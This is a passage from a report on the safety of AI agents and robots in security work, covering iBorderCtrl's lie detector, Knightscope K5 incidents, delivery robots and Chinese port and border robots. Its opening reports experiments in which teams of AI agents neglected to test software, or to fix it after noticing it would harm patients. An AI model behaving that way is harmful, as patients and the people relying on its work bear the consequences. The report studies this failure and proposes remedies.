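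In the sepsis task, the teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it would harm patients, or try to fix it once they noticed. These three behaviours statistically explained 84% of the gap between teams and single agents, though the link was weaker for the recommender. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility when people do it. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was having a coordinator write a safety specification and naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the work.

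The experiments covered software and consulting tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about control rooms. But a chain of agents that watch, sort and deliver alarms has similar gaps between jobs. If someone turns a camera to the wall, the first agent finds nothing, so the second has nothing to sort and the third has nothing to send, even though each has done its job correctly. A safety lead could run a staged event through the whole chain every day, from the camera to the guard's phone, and could reopen alarms that an agent had dismissed. People also have trouble at these boundaries, as the cancelled alert at Kenwood showed.

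### iBorderCtrl's lie detector

iBorderCtrl was a €4.5 million EU project, started in 2016, to speed up checks on travellers from outside the EU. The Intercept's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019) describes the interview. Travellers logged in at home, where an animated border guard asked them questions while a webcam filmed their faces. At the border, an officer scanned a code and saw a score out of 100 for truthfulness. The project ran voluntary trials with security agencies in Hungary, Greece and Latvia.

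O’Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018), in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*, explain how an early version produced its scores. The software divided the video into one-second slots and recorded 38 features in each, such as whether an eye was half closed. A neural network scored each slot from −1 (truthful) to +1 (deceptive). The score for an answer was the average over its *n* usable slots:

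*D* = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *dₙ*) / *n*

An answer counted as truthful if it scored −0.05 or below and as deceptive if it scored +0.05 or above. Scores in between counted as unknown, but that band covered only a twentieth of the scale, so a slight change of expression could make an honest answer count as deceptive. The network did not analyse what the person had said.

The developers trained and tested the network on 32 volunteers. Seventeen played liars, who had false identities and carried a forbidden item in their suitcase, such as soap powder standing in for drugs. The other 15 told the truth. The avatar was still only a picture, and a hidden researcher controlled its questions.

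To test the network on people it had not been trained on, the developers trained it nine times, each time leaving out one liar and one truthful person. On average, it was right about 74% of the time for liars and 76% for truthful people, but its accuracy for individuals ranged from 10% to 100%. When the training data included other moments from the interviews of the people being tested, accuracy rose to about 96%. The network had probably learned the habits of particular volunteers as well as any general sign of lying.

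The main scientific objection is that there may be no general sign of lying, and a larger sample would not have answered it. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019), in *The politics of deceptive borders*, cite reviews in which people who judged honesty from non-verbal behaviour did little better than chance. One explanation is that honest people also try to look honest when an official questions them. The developers replied to critics of such cues that their network looked for combinations of many small movements rather than any single one. But with 38 features and about 30 people to learn from, a network can easily find combinations that separate liars from truthful people by chance.

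Human officers had not found a reliable sign of deception either. The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work* (2026) reports that TSA's programme for spotting suspicious behaviour in passengers cost $900 million between 2007 and 2013. TSA had introduced it without scientific evidence that it could work.

Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik also calculated how the software would perform if it were as accurate at a real border as in the laboratory. Among 1,000 travellers, 50 of them lying, it would catch about 37 liars and wrongly flag about 232 truthful people, so only about one in seven flagged travellers would be lying.

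The Intercept's reporter was one of those wrongly flagged. She answered honestly at the Serbian-Hungarian border, but the software classified four of her 16 answers as false and gave her a score of 48. Four wrong results out of 16 is about what would be expected if the laboratory error rate for truthful people applied to each answer. The Hungarian officer said the system had suggested further checks, but nobody carried them out. Travellers did not usually see their results, so most could not dispute them. The Intercept got its reporter's results only by making a request under privacy law.

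Patrick Breyer, a German digital rights activist who later became a member of the European Parliament, sued for documents from the iBorderCtrl project in March 2019. In December 2021 the EU's General Court ruled that the public could see general discussion of the technology's reliability, ethics and legality, but that the EU's research agency could withhold details of iBorderCtrl's own tools, including their false positives, to protect commercial interests. The agency then released many documents, heavily redacted. Breyer appealed, but the Court of Justice refused full access in September 2023, according to Breyer's *iBorderCtrl*.

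In answer to Breyer's parliamentary questions, the European Commission admitted that the project had not evaluated the technology's error rate, or whether it was higher for some groups. Full disclosure might therefore not have revealed how often honest travellers were accused during the trial.

The trial ended in 2019. *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (2024) found no lie or emotion detectors deployed at EU borders, although the EU was still funding research on them. Breyer names one later project, TRESSPASS, which tested ways to assess travellers' sincerity. The EU's AI Act classes lie detectors for border use as high-risk but does not ban them.

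A language model could now hold a much better conversation than iBorderCtrl's avatar, but it still could not score honesty without a reliable sign of lying. It would be more useful for collecting facts that an officer can check, such as a hotel booking or a return ticket. A traveller can show the confirmation if the software gets a booking wrong, but has no comparable way to correct a low honesty score.

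### Which actions to delegate first

Jey Kumarasamy, a lawyer interviewed by Security Management, recommends starting with an agent that has few tools, few permissions and no very sensitive data. A site then has to decide which permissions to add. One way is to begin with the actions that are easiest to undo:

| Action | Harm if the alarm is false | Can someone undo it? | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
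| Log the event and keep the footage | Some loss of privacy | Yes, by deleting the record | Agent |
| Ask for a rescan or another camera view | A short delay | Mostly | Agent |
| Speak a warning | Someone with a right to be there is embarrassed or frightened | Partly, with an apology | Agent, at a closed site |
| Lock a door | People may be trapped | Yes, unless there is a fire or a crush | Agent, only if the door has an independent emergency release |
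| Call armed police | Officers may point guns at an innocent person | Perhaps not in time | Human who has seen the images |

If an agent dismisses a real alarm, the chance to respond may be gone within minutes. Saved footage lets a supervisor correct the agent's criteria later, but it doesn't undo a theft. An agent allowed only to log and dismiss alarms therefore still needs a measured detection rate.

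Whether to act on an alarm depends on how likely it is to be real, as well as on whether the action can be reversed. If *p* is the probability that the alarm is real, *b* the harm that acting would prevent and *c* the harm of acting on a false alarm, acting is worthwhile when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*. In the example with 2,000 cameras, about one escalated event in 32 was real, so an action had to prevent more than 31 times as much harm as it would cause on a false alarm, which a rescan often would.

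An attack could kill many people, but armed police can usually be called after a person has looked at the images, so letting the agent call them prevents only the harm that would occur during that delay. This benefit is small if a reviewer answers within 30 seconds, but large if nobody is at the desk. The compromise for school alerts would work here too. The agent would call only if no reviewer responded in time, and would tell the dispatcher that no human had confirmed the alarm.

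Lawyers who spoke to Security Management said the organisation that deploys an agent would almost certainly be legally responsible for such a decision. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to honour a refund its chatbot had wrongly offered, although the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Some of the most useful actions carry very little risk. At the Louvre, an agent allowed only to put the right camera feed on a guard's screen might have made up the missing 30 seconds.

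## Knightscope's patrol robots

A patrol robot can run into someone, unlike software that sorts camera alarms. The best-known patrol robot in the US is the K5, an egg-shaped machine on wheels made by the California company Knightscope. K5s have patrolled shopping centres, car parks, airports and a subway station. One knocked down a toddler, one fell into a fountain, and one had an emergency button that did not connect to the police. Knightscope publishes the hours its robots have operated but no injury rate.

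### What the K5 does alone

The current K5 is 164 cm tall and 89 cm wide, weighs 190 kg and travels at up to 3 mph (1.34 metres per second), according to Donaldson's *In safe hands*. It detects obstacles with six lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, and 13 sonar sensors, which use sound. Four video cameras give it a 360-degree view, and a thermal camera detects fires and people in the dark.

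Knightscope's engineers visit each site before a robot starts work, and installation and debugging can take three to five days each. The robot maps its surroundings and works out its position from its sensors. The client sets the patrol schedule. On patrol, it steers around obstacles and can raise an alert about a person in a restricted area, but people decide how to respond. They can watch the video, speak through the robot's loudspeaker or tell it to park.

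The contract determines who watches the robots' video. Police forces can send it to their own dispatchers or officers, while private clients can have Knightscope's analysts watch it around the clock. If a client has no control room and declines this service, there may be nobody watching. The video travels over the mobile phone network. Knightscope expected the network to be always available, but encountered outages, even in cities.

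The K5 has a narrow operating domain of mapped sites with smooth surfaces, gradients of up to 20% and temperatures from 0 to 46°C. Donaldson is therefore too generous in equating its independence with Level 5, the top of the scale for self-driving cars, which means driving anywhere a person could. The narrow domain helps safety because Knightscope has far fewer situations to test than a carmaker does.

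### The toddler at Stanford Shopping Center

On 7 July 2016, a K5 collided with 16-month-old Harwin Cheng at a shopping centre in Palo Alto, California. *K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* (Crowe, 2016) reports the family's account. The company gave a different one in its field incident report (Knightscope, 2016).

| | The family | Knightscope |
|---|---|---|
| The collision | The robot hit the boy's head and he fell face down | The boy ran towards the robot, which veered left, and he then ran backwards into its front |
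| What the robot did next | It kept moving and ran over his right foot | It stopped, and resumed its patrol once the path was clear |
| Injuries | A swollen foot and a scraped leg | A scraped leg and a bruise with minor swelling |
| Earlier incidents | A guard said the robot had hurt another child days before | None reported |

The most important disagreement is over whether the robot stopped. Video or a record of the motors' speed might settle it, but the company's report includes neither.

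Even if Knightscope's account is right, the robot had a sensing fault. The company says that the robot's sensors registered no vibration and that its motors did not react as they would to an obstacle. The contact may have been light, but it injured a child and the robot did not detect it. The robot then resumed its patrol before anyone had checked what happened. Veering may also have been a mistake, because it works only if the child keeps going the same way.

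The shopping centre suspended its robots while it investigated, according to The Stanford Daily's *Knightscope issues report on robot incident at Stanford Mall*. Knightscope apologised for a "freakish accident" and promised continuous improvement, but did not name any change to the sensors or software in its report. One possible change is to keep the robot stopped after any suspected contact until a person has looked at the video. That would interrupt many patrols, because children like to touch the robot, but a remote operator could clear most of these stops in seconds.

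### How far a K5 travels before it stops

Suppose a K5 is moving at its top speed of *v* = 1.34 m/s. It takes *t* = 0.5 seconds to react to an obstacle and then slows at *a* = 1 m/s². The reaction time and the braking rate are assumptions. The robot's stopping distance is

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a* = 0.67 + 0.90 ≈ 1.6 metres

At a round 180 kg, it carries about 160 joules of energy (½*mv*²) when it starts to brake. At 1 mph, which Knightscope gave as the typical speed in 2016, both figures are much lower:

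| Speed | Distance before braking | Distance while braking | Total | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mph (0.45 m/s) | 0.22 m | 0.10 m | 0.32 m | 18 J |
| 3 mph (1.34 m/s) | 0.67 m | 0.90 m | 1.57 m | 160 J |

Suppose a small child steps out from behind a pillar one metre ahead of a robot at top speed. The robot covers two-thirds of that metre before its brakes come on, and it hits the child at about 1.07 m/s with 100 joules of energy left. A lower speed would help, but better sensors on the robot would not help much, because the pillar hides the child until the last moment. At 1 mph the robot would stop with more than half a metre to spare. If a child could appear only half a metre ahead, the robot would have to travel at 0.62 m/s or less to stop in time. Its map should therefore mark blind corners and set lower speed limits near them.

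The sensors matter more in an open hall. The robot needs 1.84 seconds to stop from top speed, and a child running at 1.5 m/s travels nearly 2.8 metres in that time, so the sensors must cover almost three metres to each side as well as the path ahead. They must also detect small children close to the robot. The K5 has a lidar near the top of its head, and from there the top of an 80-centimetre toddler one metre away is almost 40 degrees below the horizontal. Sensors closer to the ground must cover any space near the robot that is outside the lidar's range of view.

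A remote supervisor could not prevent this collision. If the video arrived half a second late and the supervisor took a second to press stop, the robot would travel two metres before it began to brake.

Stopping in time doesn't prevent every injury, since a child can run into a stationary robot. A low speed does little to protect a foot under a wheel, because the robot weighs the same at any speed. Protecting feet requires a low skirt that pushes them away, or a bumper that cuts the motors on contact. Safety standards such as ISO 13482 and UL 3300 address hazards like these.

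### The fountain in Washington

On 17 July 2017, a K5 patrolling Washington Harbour, a complex of shops and offices in Washington, DC, fell down some steps into a fountain, according to The Sydney Morning Herald's *Revealed* (2017). Knightscope said data from the robot showed that it had skidded on loose bricks after an algorithm failed to detect the uneven surface, Keating (2017) reports in *The 'suicidal robot' that drowned in a fountain didn't kill itself*.

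This was mainly a sensing fault, but the map may have contributed if it allowed a route too close to the steps. If loose brick reduced the braking in the earlier example to 0.3 m/s², the robot would need 3.7 metres to stop from top speed instead of 1.6. A no-entry strip along the top of the steps would leave room for a skid, even if the sensors missed the loose bricks.

Knightscope sent a replacement within 48 hours, which restored the patrol but did not in itself fix the fault. The company has since moved the K5's two powered wheels from the sides to the front. Donaldson says this helps the robot handle varied terrain, but does not connect the change with the fountain accident. People joked about the accident, and Knightscope joined in on Twitter, but a machine of that weight could badly injure anyone standing at the bottom of the steps.

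### A button that did not reach the police

The K5 in Salt Lake Park in Huntington Park, California, had "POLICE" on its body and an emergency alert button. In 2019 a fight broke out nearby, and a visitor, Cogo Guebara, ran to the robot and pressed the button repeatedly. The robot told her to step out of the way and continued along its route, reminding visitors to keep the park clean. Her companion called 911 instead. About 15 minutes later, after the fight had ended, an ambulance crew took away a woman with a bleeding head, according to NBC News' *A RoboCop, a park and a fight* (2019).

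The police chief, Cosme Lozano, told NBC News that the button was not yet connected to his department and that calls went to Knightscope. Only Knightscope could watch the live video. Nothing was wrong with the robot's sensors or map. The robot had been in the park since June, but the police had put up no signs explaining what it did because Lozano did not want to advertise features that weren't ready.

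That worry was reasonable, but a button on a robot marked "POLICE" already suggests to people that they can use it to call for help. Visitors had started to rely on the robot, and a snack bar worker said they felt secure enough to leave their children near it. Knightscope's Stacy Stephens told NBC News that uncertainty about the robot's abilities helps to deter criminals, but the same uncertainty misled Guebara. People who need help have to know whether the button works, even if would-be thieves are left unsure about the cameras.

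A disconnected button can be worse than no button, because people lose time pressing it before they call for help. Covering it until the line was ready would have solved the problem at almost no cost. Lozano promised that calls would eventually go to the police dispatch centre. On the current K5, the button calls a number that the client chooses. That number can be a direct line to the police, but a wrong number or an unanswered phone would cause the same failure. Staff could check for both by pressing the button at the start of each shift.

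### Two officers for one robot

In April 2023, New York's police announced a seven-month trial of a K5 in the Times Square subway station, at first with a human partner (Fortune, 2023). The patrols lasted only two months, from early October to early December. Two officers had to accompany the robot at all times, and Mayor Eric Adams suggested that this was to stop people vandalising it. He promised that it would later work without the officers. Sommerfeldt reports in *NYPD ‘robocop’ no longer patrolling following end of pilot program* that the robot instead went into a storage room in the station with months left on its contract.

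The city let the programme lapse in 2024 and has not explained why. Sommerfeldt quotes Shane Ferro, a Legal Aid Society lawyer, as saying the police never explained what the robot could do that the station's cameras weren't already doing. The robot also couldn't climb stairs, a serious limitation in a subway station. Popular Science's *NYPD retires big, egg-shaped subway surveillance robot* found it unclear whether the robot had any meaningful effect on crime.

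Adams called the robot a good investment at $9 an hour, a price based on steady use. If the city paid the full $12,250 it had announced and the robot worked from midnight to 6 am every night for two months, each hour cost about $33, not counting the cost of the two officers.

The trial could not show that the robot was safe without a human present, because it never patrolled alone. Even if it had patrolled alone for all of those roughly 366 hours without hurting anyone, the 95% upper bound on its injury rate, by the rule of three, would have been one injury every 122 hours.

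### Where patrol robots work now

Proof News, a nonprofit outlet, found evidence of at least 21 deployments of security robots in the US since 2015. At least 13 of them had ended by summer 2026. Knightscope had the most contracts and most of the cancellations (404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*). The count relied on news reports and answers from contract holders, so it probably missed many private sites.

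Dublin, Ohio, ended a two-year trial of a K5 after less than ten months, saying that the robot did not fully meet the city's needs, according to Knutsson (2026), in *Ohio robot cop retires after zero arrests*. The city spent more than $67,000 on the robot, which led to no arrests, tickets or criminal cases. Those counts are a poor measure of a robot meant to deter crime, since a perfect deterrent would also lead to no arrests.

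K5s at airports have patrolled public areas and doors but have not screened passengers. Knightscope (2018) described one major American airport that used its machines to record licence plates and warn arriving passengers against unauthorised taxis. San Antonio International Airport tested a K5 for a month in 2024 and decided against a $21,000 lease. A spokesperson told Proof News that the robot had trouble scanning badges, communicating and finding its way around. The spokesperson also said it did not respond efficiently to a door alarm, which is a failure of procedural safety.

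Knightscope is still winning business. In September 2026 it reported 109 contracts and awards since May (Knightscope, 2026), though that is not a count of working robots. It has also bought a company that employs human guards. Its chief executive, William Santana Li, told Proof News that neither technology nor people can do everything, but that the combination can be powerful. In October, however, Knightscope announced software that it says lets one analyst patrol and protect a whole site from anywhere. A remote analyst can call for help but can't give first aid or hold a door, so a site that relies on this software still needs someone nearby.

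### How often does a K5 hurt someone?

No published injury rate exists, but the 2016 incident report allows a rough estimate. Knightscope said that its K5s had covered more than 25,000 miles in more than 35,000 hours. One injury in that time is about 29 per million hours, or 25 per million kilometres. With only one event, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 160 per million hours. The estimate is also probably too high, because the company published these totals just after its first reported injury. If the guard was right about the other child, the estimate would double.

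Donaldson gives a later total of more than 2.5 million hours for Knightscope's robots. At the 2016 rate, they would have caused about 71 injuries in that time. The AI Incident Database's *Knightscope* page lists only one collision with a person, the one at the shopping centre. The robots may have become much safer, but the database depends largely on press reports, which rarely cover minor injuries such as a bruised shin.

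The hours are also weaker evidence than they look because most of them come from older versions of the robots. Knightscope updates its software every two weeks and introduces new hardware every three to nine months. In Europe, a laboratory pass for bag-screening software covers only the version tested. Knightscope's total would be far more useful if the company published the number of injuries and the distance travelled for each version.

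### Injuries from delivery robots

Robots that deliver food on pavements provide more evidence about collisions with pedestrians. In September 2023, one of Starship Technologies' robots knocked down Trudy Perez, a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University. Van Buhler (2023), a police officer who watched the security footage, reported that the robot passed her, then abruptly reversed as she crossed behind it. It moved away, then reversed towards her again while she was on the ground. The officer saw nothing in front of the robot that would explain why it reversed.

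Perez sued in July 2026. Arizona law requires the company to have someone who monitors the robot and can take control, and Perez alleges that this person either failed to intervene or steered the robot into her, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026). If the software reversed by itself, the operator probably had too little time to react.

In Chicago, Anthony Jonas needed stitches after he stumbled over a delivery robot and hit his eyelid on its flag (CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*). In Tallinn in October 2026, a Starship robot entered a crossing on a red light. A bus braked sharply and hit it, injuring up to nine passengers. Starship said the robot misread the light because of night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the position of the signals (The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies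 delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*).

An injury rate can't be calculated from these cases either. Chicago requires companies to report injuries, but in December 2025 campaigners were still asking the city to publish its safety data. By then, more than 350 people had submitted incident reports through a petition against delivery robots (Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025)). People who sign such a petition are more likely than others to have had a bad experience, and the reports include blocked pavements as well as collisions.

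Even a good rate for delivery robots would not apply directly to the K5. Chicago's delivery robots can travel at 5 mph, and at that speed a 65 kg machine has as much kinetic energy as a 180 kg K5 at 3 mph. Delivery robots are also lower and easier to trip over, and they cross roads, which a K5 in a shopping centre does not. But a K5 could have some of the same faults, such as reversing without checking behind it.

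Glass is another shared hazard, because shopping centres and airports have a lot of it. In March 2026, two delivery robots crashed into glass bus shelters in Chicago within two days. In one crash, three sensors on a Serve Robotics robot failed at the same time, according to the company's chief executive in GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026). Clean glass can defeat several sensors at once, so adding more of the same kinds gives much less protection than it would if they failed independently. Three independent sensors that each missed one obstacle in 1,000 would all miss the same obstacle only once in a billion. In the other crash, a remote operator for Coco Robotics chose a path through the shelter because the glass was hard to see.

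Coco gave its operators more training. Serve changed its software so that its robots slow down near bus shelters. Serve's fix is more dependable because it works even when the sensors miss the glass. Knightscope could similarly mark glass walls on a K5's map, but someone would have to update the map whenever a shop moved its doors.

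## Inspection robots at Chinese ports and border crossings

Some of the robots at Chinese ports and borders do more specific checks than Knightscope's wheeled robots, which patrol and call people when something looks wrong. Since March 2026, a four-legged robot has read container numbers and seals for customs officers at Ningbo-Zhoushan, one of the world's busiest ports. A humanoid robot patrols beside officers at a crossing in Shenzhen. News reports have also described humanoids guarding the border with Vietnam, but the evidence for that is poor. Officials have published figures on how fast these machines work, but very little on how safe they are around people.

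### Reading containers at Ningbo-Zhoushan

A shipping container has a number painted on it and, once loaded, a numbered seal on its doors. The seal is a bolt or cable that someone has to cut to open them. Inspectors compare both numbers with the shipping documents. If the container number doesn't match, it may be the wrong container, and if the seal number doesn't match, someone may have opened it.

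On 2 March 2026, a robot made by the Chinese company Unitree began doing this check at the port's Meishan terminal. China Daily's *Ningbo-Zhoushan Port pioneers AI robot for container inspections* (2026) describes the procedure. A customs officer sends an instruction through a dedicated system, and the robot plans a route between the stacked containers, avoids obstacles, and photographs the numbers and seals. Software reads them, and the robot immediately uploads the images for verification, which leaves a record for later audits. The check used to take four to six people more than an hour and now takes 20 minutes.

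An officer still starts each inspection, and someone has to decide what to do about a mismatch. China Daily does not say whether an officer looks at every photograph or only at the mismatches. If officers look only at the mismatches, the process is alarm-only viewing, and no officer will see a changed seal that the software accepts.

Keeping people out of the yard is a safety benefit. Driverless and manned trucks share the lanes at Meishan, according to *Zhejiang Ningbo Zhoushan Port promotes green and digital-intelligent transformation*, and a person on foot could be run over. A truck that hits the robot destroys only a machine, though a driver who swerves to avoid it could still hurt someone. The port has not published any tests of how the robot reacts to a truck or a worker. The Chinese transport ministry's *Guide to Digital and Intelligent Technology for Smart Ports* lists helmets and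 wristbands that track workers' positions. A port could use them to stop a robot when somebody comes near.

The terminal had an inspection robot before this one. *Digital upgrade transforms Ningbo-Zhoushan Port* (Chen, 2025) mentions a patrol robot that scans the hazardous goods area for gas leaks and unusual temperatures. That robot needs electronics that can't ignite leaking gas.

### If the robot misreads a seal

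According to China Daily, the software recognises container numbers with more than 99% accuracy. That means fewer than ten misreadings in 1,000 if the figure applies to whole numbers, but if it applies to single characters, the software could read as few as 90% of the 11-character numbers correctly (0.99^11). The last character is a check digit calculated from the other ten, so the software can detect most misreadings and the robot can take another photograph.

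Seal numbers have no standard check digit, and the port has not published an accuracy figure for them. They are also harder to photograph, because a seal is small, often dirty, and may hang with its number facing the door, in which case a person would turn it over to read it.

Suppose the software misreads 1% of seals, and one seal in 1,000 has been replaced. A round of 1,000 containers would then produce about ten false mismatches and one real one. An officer could settle most of them from the photographs. If a photograph was unclear, someone would have to walk to the container, and customs might hold it or open it. The usual harm from a false mismatch is therefore delay, which matters most for perishable cargo such as fruit.

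A replaced seal that passes as the original is more serious. A random misreading is very unlikely to cause this, because it would have to turn the new seal's number into the exact number in the documents. The risk is much higher if the software accepts near matches to reduce false alarms, because a smuggler could then use a seal that differs by one character. The software should read the seal without access to the expected number, and only then compare the two.

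Reading a seal's number correctly doesn't prove that the seal is intact, since a thief can cut the bolt and glue it back together. US customs guidance describes a four-step check: view the seal, verify its number, tug it and twist it. Photographs cover only the first two steps. Officers could do the other two by hand on a random sample of containers.

### Walker S2 at Fangchenggang

In November 2025 the Shenzhen company UBTECH announced a 264 million yuan (about $37 million) contract in Fangchenggang, a port city near the Vietnamese border. The contract was mainly for the Walker S2, a full-size humanoid robot that can swap its own batteries. Deliveries were to start in December.

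IBTimes UK's *China Deploys Robots to Patrol Border Crossings as 'Embodied AI' Goes Public* describes only what the robots were expected to do, although its headline presents them as already deployed at the border. By July 2026, Wojciechowska (2026) was reporting in *Chinese borders under the control of humanoid robots* that they had entered service there.

The contract itself covered a centre for collecting humanoid data and testing robots, plus an AI education project, according to KrASIA's *UBTech lands major contract*. AFP's *Humanoid robots to guide crowds at border crossings* (2025) also identifies the customer as a testing centre, which would try out uses such as helping with border management. In October 2026, Xinhua's *Vibrant China Research Tour: Fangchenggang, Guangxi* (2026) showed humanoids at the city's test centre and education base but did not name their maker.

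| Task | Planned for the Walker S2 | Shown by Xinhua in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Guide queues, direct vehicles and answer travellers' questions | Yes | No |
| Patrol waiting areas and look for blocked exits | Yes | No |
| Check container numbers and seals | Yes | No |
| Inspect steel, copper and aluminium plants | Yes | No |
| Collect training data | Yes | Yes |
| Carry objects and swap batteries | Yes | Yes, as demonstrations |
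| Dance for visitors | No | Yes |

Unreported trials at the crossing seem unlikely, because Chinese state media publicised the Ningbo robot within days and a humanoid working at the Vietnamese border would be more newsworthy. A test centre is also the right place to start, because engineers can record falls and misread seals there without travellers in the way.

In the US, the robotics company Foundation pitched humanoid robots for border surveillance to homeland security officials in August 2026, but the OECD's *AI Humanoid Robots Proposed for U.S.-Mexico Border Security* reports no formal contracts.

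### Robots already at work on the border

Elsewhere in China, humanoid robots patrol with officers beside them. At Huanggang, a crossing between Shenzhen and Hong Kong, one walks with police inside a limited area and looks for stranded travellers and unusual loitering, according to *Shenzhen border inspection uses digital intelligence for easier clearance* (Wu and Zhang, 2026). At Shenzhen's airport, the T800 robot monitors crowd density on joint patrols with police. Like the K5's patrols in Times Square, these escorted patrols can't show that a robot is safe alone.

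The same airport has two simpler robots that roam the area before security and remind passengers to throw away lighters. Liang (2026) reports in *Experience the "cyber" airport* that they collect about 25 kg of lighters and similar items a day. At 20 grams each, that is about 1,250 items that can no longer set off alarms at the checkpoint. The robots don't assess passengers, so their mistakes do little harm.

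At Youyiguan, another crossing into Vietnam, much of the automation is in the truck lanes. Drivers register their faces and fingerprints in advance. When a truck arrives, the system checks the driver against those records, an officer checks the result, and the barrier lifts. Yan (2026), in *"Acceleration" at a thousand-year-old pass*, reports that this takes as little as 15 seconds instead of about a minute, and that one officer now covers three lanes instead of one. At that speed, with all three lanes full, the officer would have to approve a truck every five seconds. The average pace is slower, since just over a million vehicles crossed in 2025, or about one every 14 seconds across the whole crossing if it was open 11 hours a day. The officer may check each result properly when traffic is light but approve it as a formality when the lanes are busy.

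On a new freight route at Youyiguan, cranes will load containers onto driverless trucks, which will pass through customs and border control on their way to the frontier. The Chinese side tested the outbound route with real cargo in February 2026, and the Vietnamese half is due in October 2027. The route can take only standard containers, so machinery and other awkward loads will still need the old lanes.

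At Erenhot, on the Mongolian border, six officers used to ride on each international train for the last five kilometres, in winter temperatures of −20 to −30°C. A border officer, Zhang Junwang, built a 6.5 kg device that clings to the outside of a carriage, sends live video and lets a remote officer speak through a loudspeaker. Two of these devices, one on each side of the train, now replace the six officers. Zhang says in Northnews's *A "comrade-in-arms" at the national gate* (2026) that the device has been used on more than 500 trains without a fault.

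The 500 trips without a fault are good evidence, by the rule of three, that the device fails on fewer than 0.6% of trips. Zhang doesn't say whether anyone staged an intrusion, so the trips aren't evidence of how well the device detects one. The device is held on by an electromagnet. An ordinary electromagnet lets go when it loses power, so without a safety line the 6.5 kg device would fall beside the track if this happened on a moving train.

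### The traffic robot in Shenzhen

Since March 2026, a humanoid robot has directed vehicles at a busy junction in Shenzhen's Longgang district with no police officer on site. Shenzhen Daily's *Humanoid robot now running traffic duty in Longgang* (2026) reports that the robot makes standard police gestures in time with the traffic lights. It also uses its cameras to look for violations, such as riding an e-bike without a helmet, and responds with a whistle and a corrective gesture.

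This is a fairly safe way to begin, because the lights still control the junction and drivers can follow them if the robot freezes with its arms down. A wrong gesture is more dangerous, because the robot wears a police uniform and looks human from a distance, and Chinese drivers must follow an officer's directions when one is controlling traffic. A driver who sees it wave traffic forward against a red light might obey. A runtime monitor could prevent this by comparing each gesture with the state of the lights and lowering the robot's arms if the two don't match.

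The authorities plan to use robots to help with drink-driving checks, the initial handling of accident scenes and evidence collection. Traffic lights cannot serve as a backup in those jobs, and a mistake could lead to a false accusation. Shenzhen Daily does not report an error rate for the violations the robot already detects.

### What the reliability figures measure

In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports 96% success for a real humanoid running the company's models on a single job, picking and packing car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines.

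Both figures measure task completion, not safety. A robot can fail a task by stopping, which hurts nobody, or step on someone's foot on its way to the shelf and still complete the task. The figures also don't show how safe the robot is around the public, because nobody can get hurt in a simulation and children don't run across a production line. Efficiency figures don't measure safety either. MERICS's *UBTech* notes that UBTECH said in January 2026 that the Walker S2 was at most half as efficient as human workers, but a slow robot can be either safe or dangerous.

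A crowd test would have to count falls, collisions and injuries per hour. To show with 95% confidence that a humanoid injures someone less than once in 10,000 hours, testers would need 30,000 hours without an injury, which would take ten robots 300 days at ten hours a day. Even that rate may be too high for a large fleet. UBTECH planned to be able to build 5,000 industrial humanoids a year by 2026, according to AAP's *UBTECH Humanoid Robot Walker S2 Begins Mass Production and Delivery*. If 5,000 robots each worked ten hours a day among people, one injury per 10,000 hours would mean five injuries a day.

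The published accounts of the Chinese deployments give speeds, workloads and numbers of checks, but no injury or collision rates.

### Chinese standards

China is writing standards for humanoids quickly, but in early December 2026 none of its mandatory ones exist yet.

| Standards | Status | Binding? | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six national standards | In force from 1 April 2027 | No | Perception, planning, movement, handling objects and simulated testing |
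| Five industry standards | Issued on 16 November 2026 | No | Grading of abilities, key parts and robot training |
| Nine proposed national standards | Open for comment from 3 to 9 December 2026 | Yes, if adopted | Includes electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design |

The six national standards suggest a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people, which Beijing Daily's *From "each speaking its own language" to "comparable on the same ruler"* (2026) calls a safety red line. But RFID World's *First six national standards for humanoid robots released* (2026) describes the standards as recommended, so companies are not required to follow the limit.

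The speed limit would still help if companies kept to it. Assuming the same reaction time and braking as for the K5, a robot walking at 0.5 m/s would stop in about 0.4 metres, compared with one metre at 1 m/s. But a legged robot falls when its power is cut, and a low walking speed does little to protect someone standing next to it.

Most of the other published requirements cover how well a robot performs tasks. A robot should pick up rigid objects at least 90% of the time, and fragile or soft ones at least 85% of the time. E Lei, who works on standards at the Beijing centre that led the drafting of the movement standard, told Beijing Daily that these figures are minimums. A buyer can use them to compare two robots, but they don't show whether either one should work in a waiting hall.

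The nine mandatory humanoid standards matter more for safety, but in its notice on them, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (2026) is still asking whether to start work. According to *China plans a standard for the ethical design of humanoid robots* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), one standard would make humanoids continually signal that they are robots whenever they are switched on, and give each machine a code that nobody can alter. The signalling requirement could affect robots in police uniform. The code would help investigators link an injury to a particular machine, and to its software version if the maker keeps good records.

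Zhou (2026) reports in *Guide to national humanoid robot standards to open for comment* that a draft government plan calls for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, including some on safety governance. The robot at Ningbo has four legs, so standards written for humanoids would not cover it.

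## Robots that inspect nuclear sites

Before a robot starts work at a British nuclear site, the site's operator has to show in writing that the work will be safe enough. Researchers at the University of Manchester have spent several years developing these written safety arguments for autonomous inspection robots. They have published far more about safety than the operators of the Chinese port and border robots, but nearly all their evidence comes from simulations and laboratories.

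### The robot and the room

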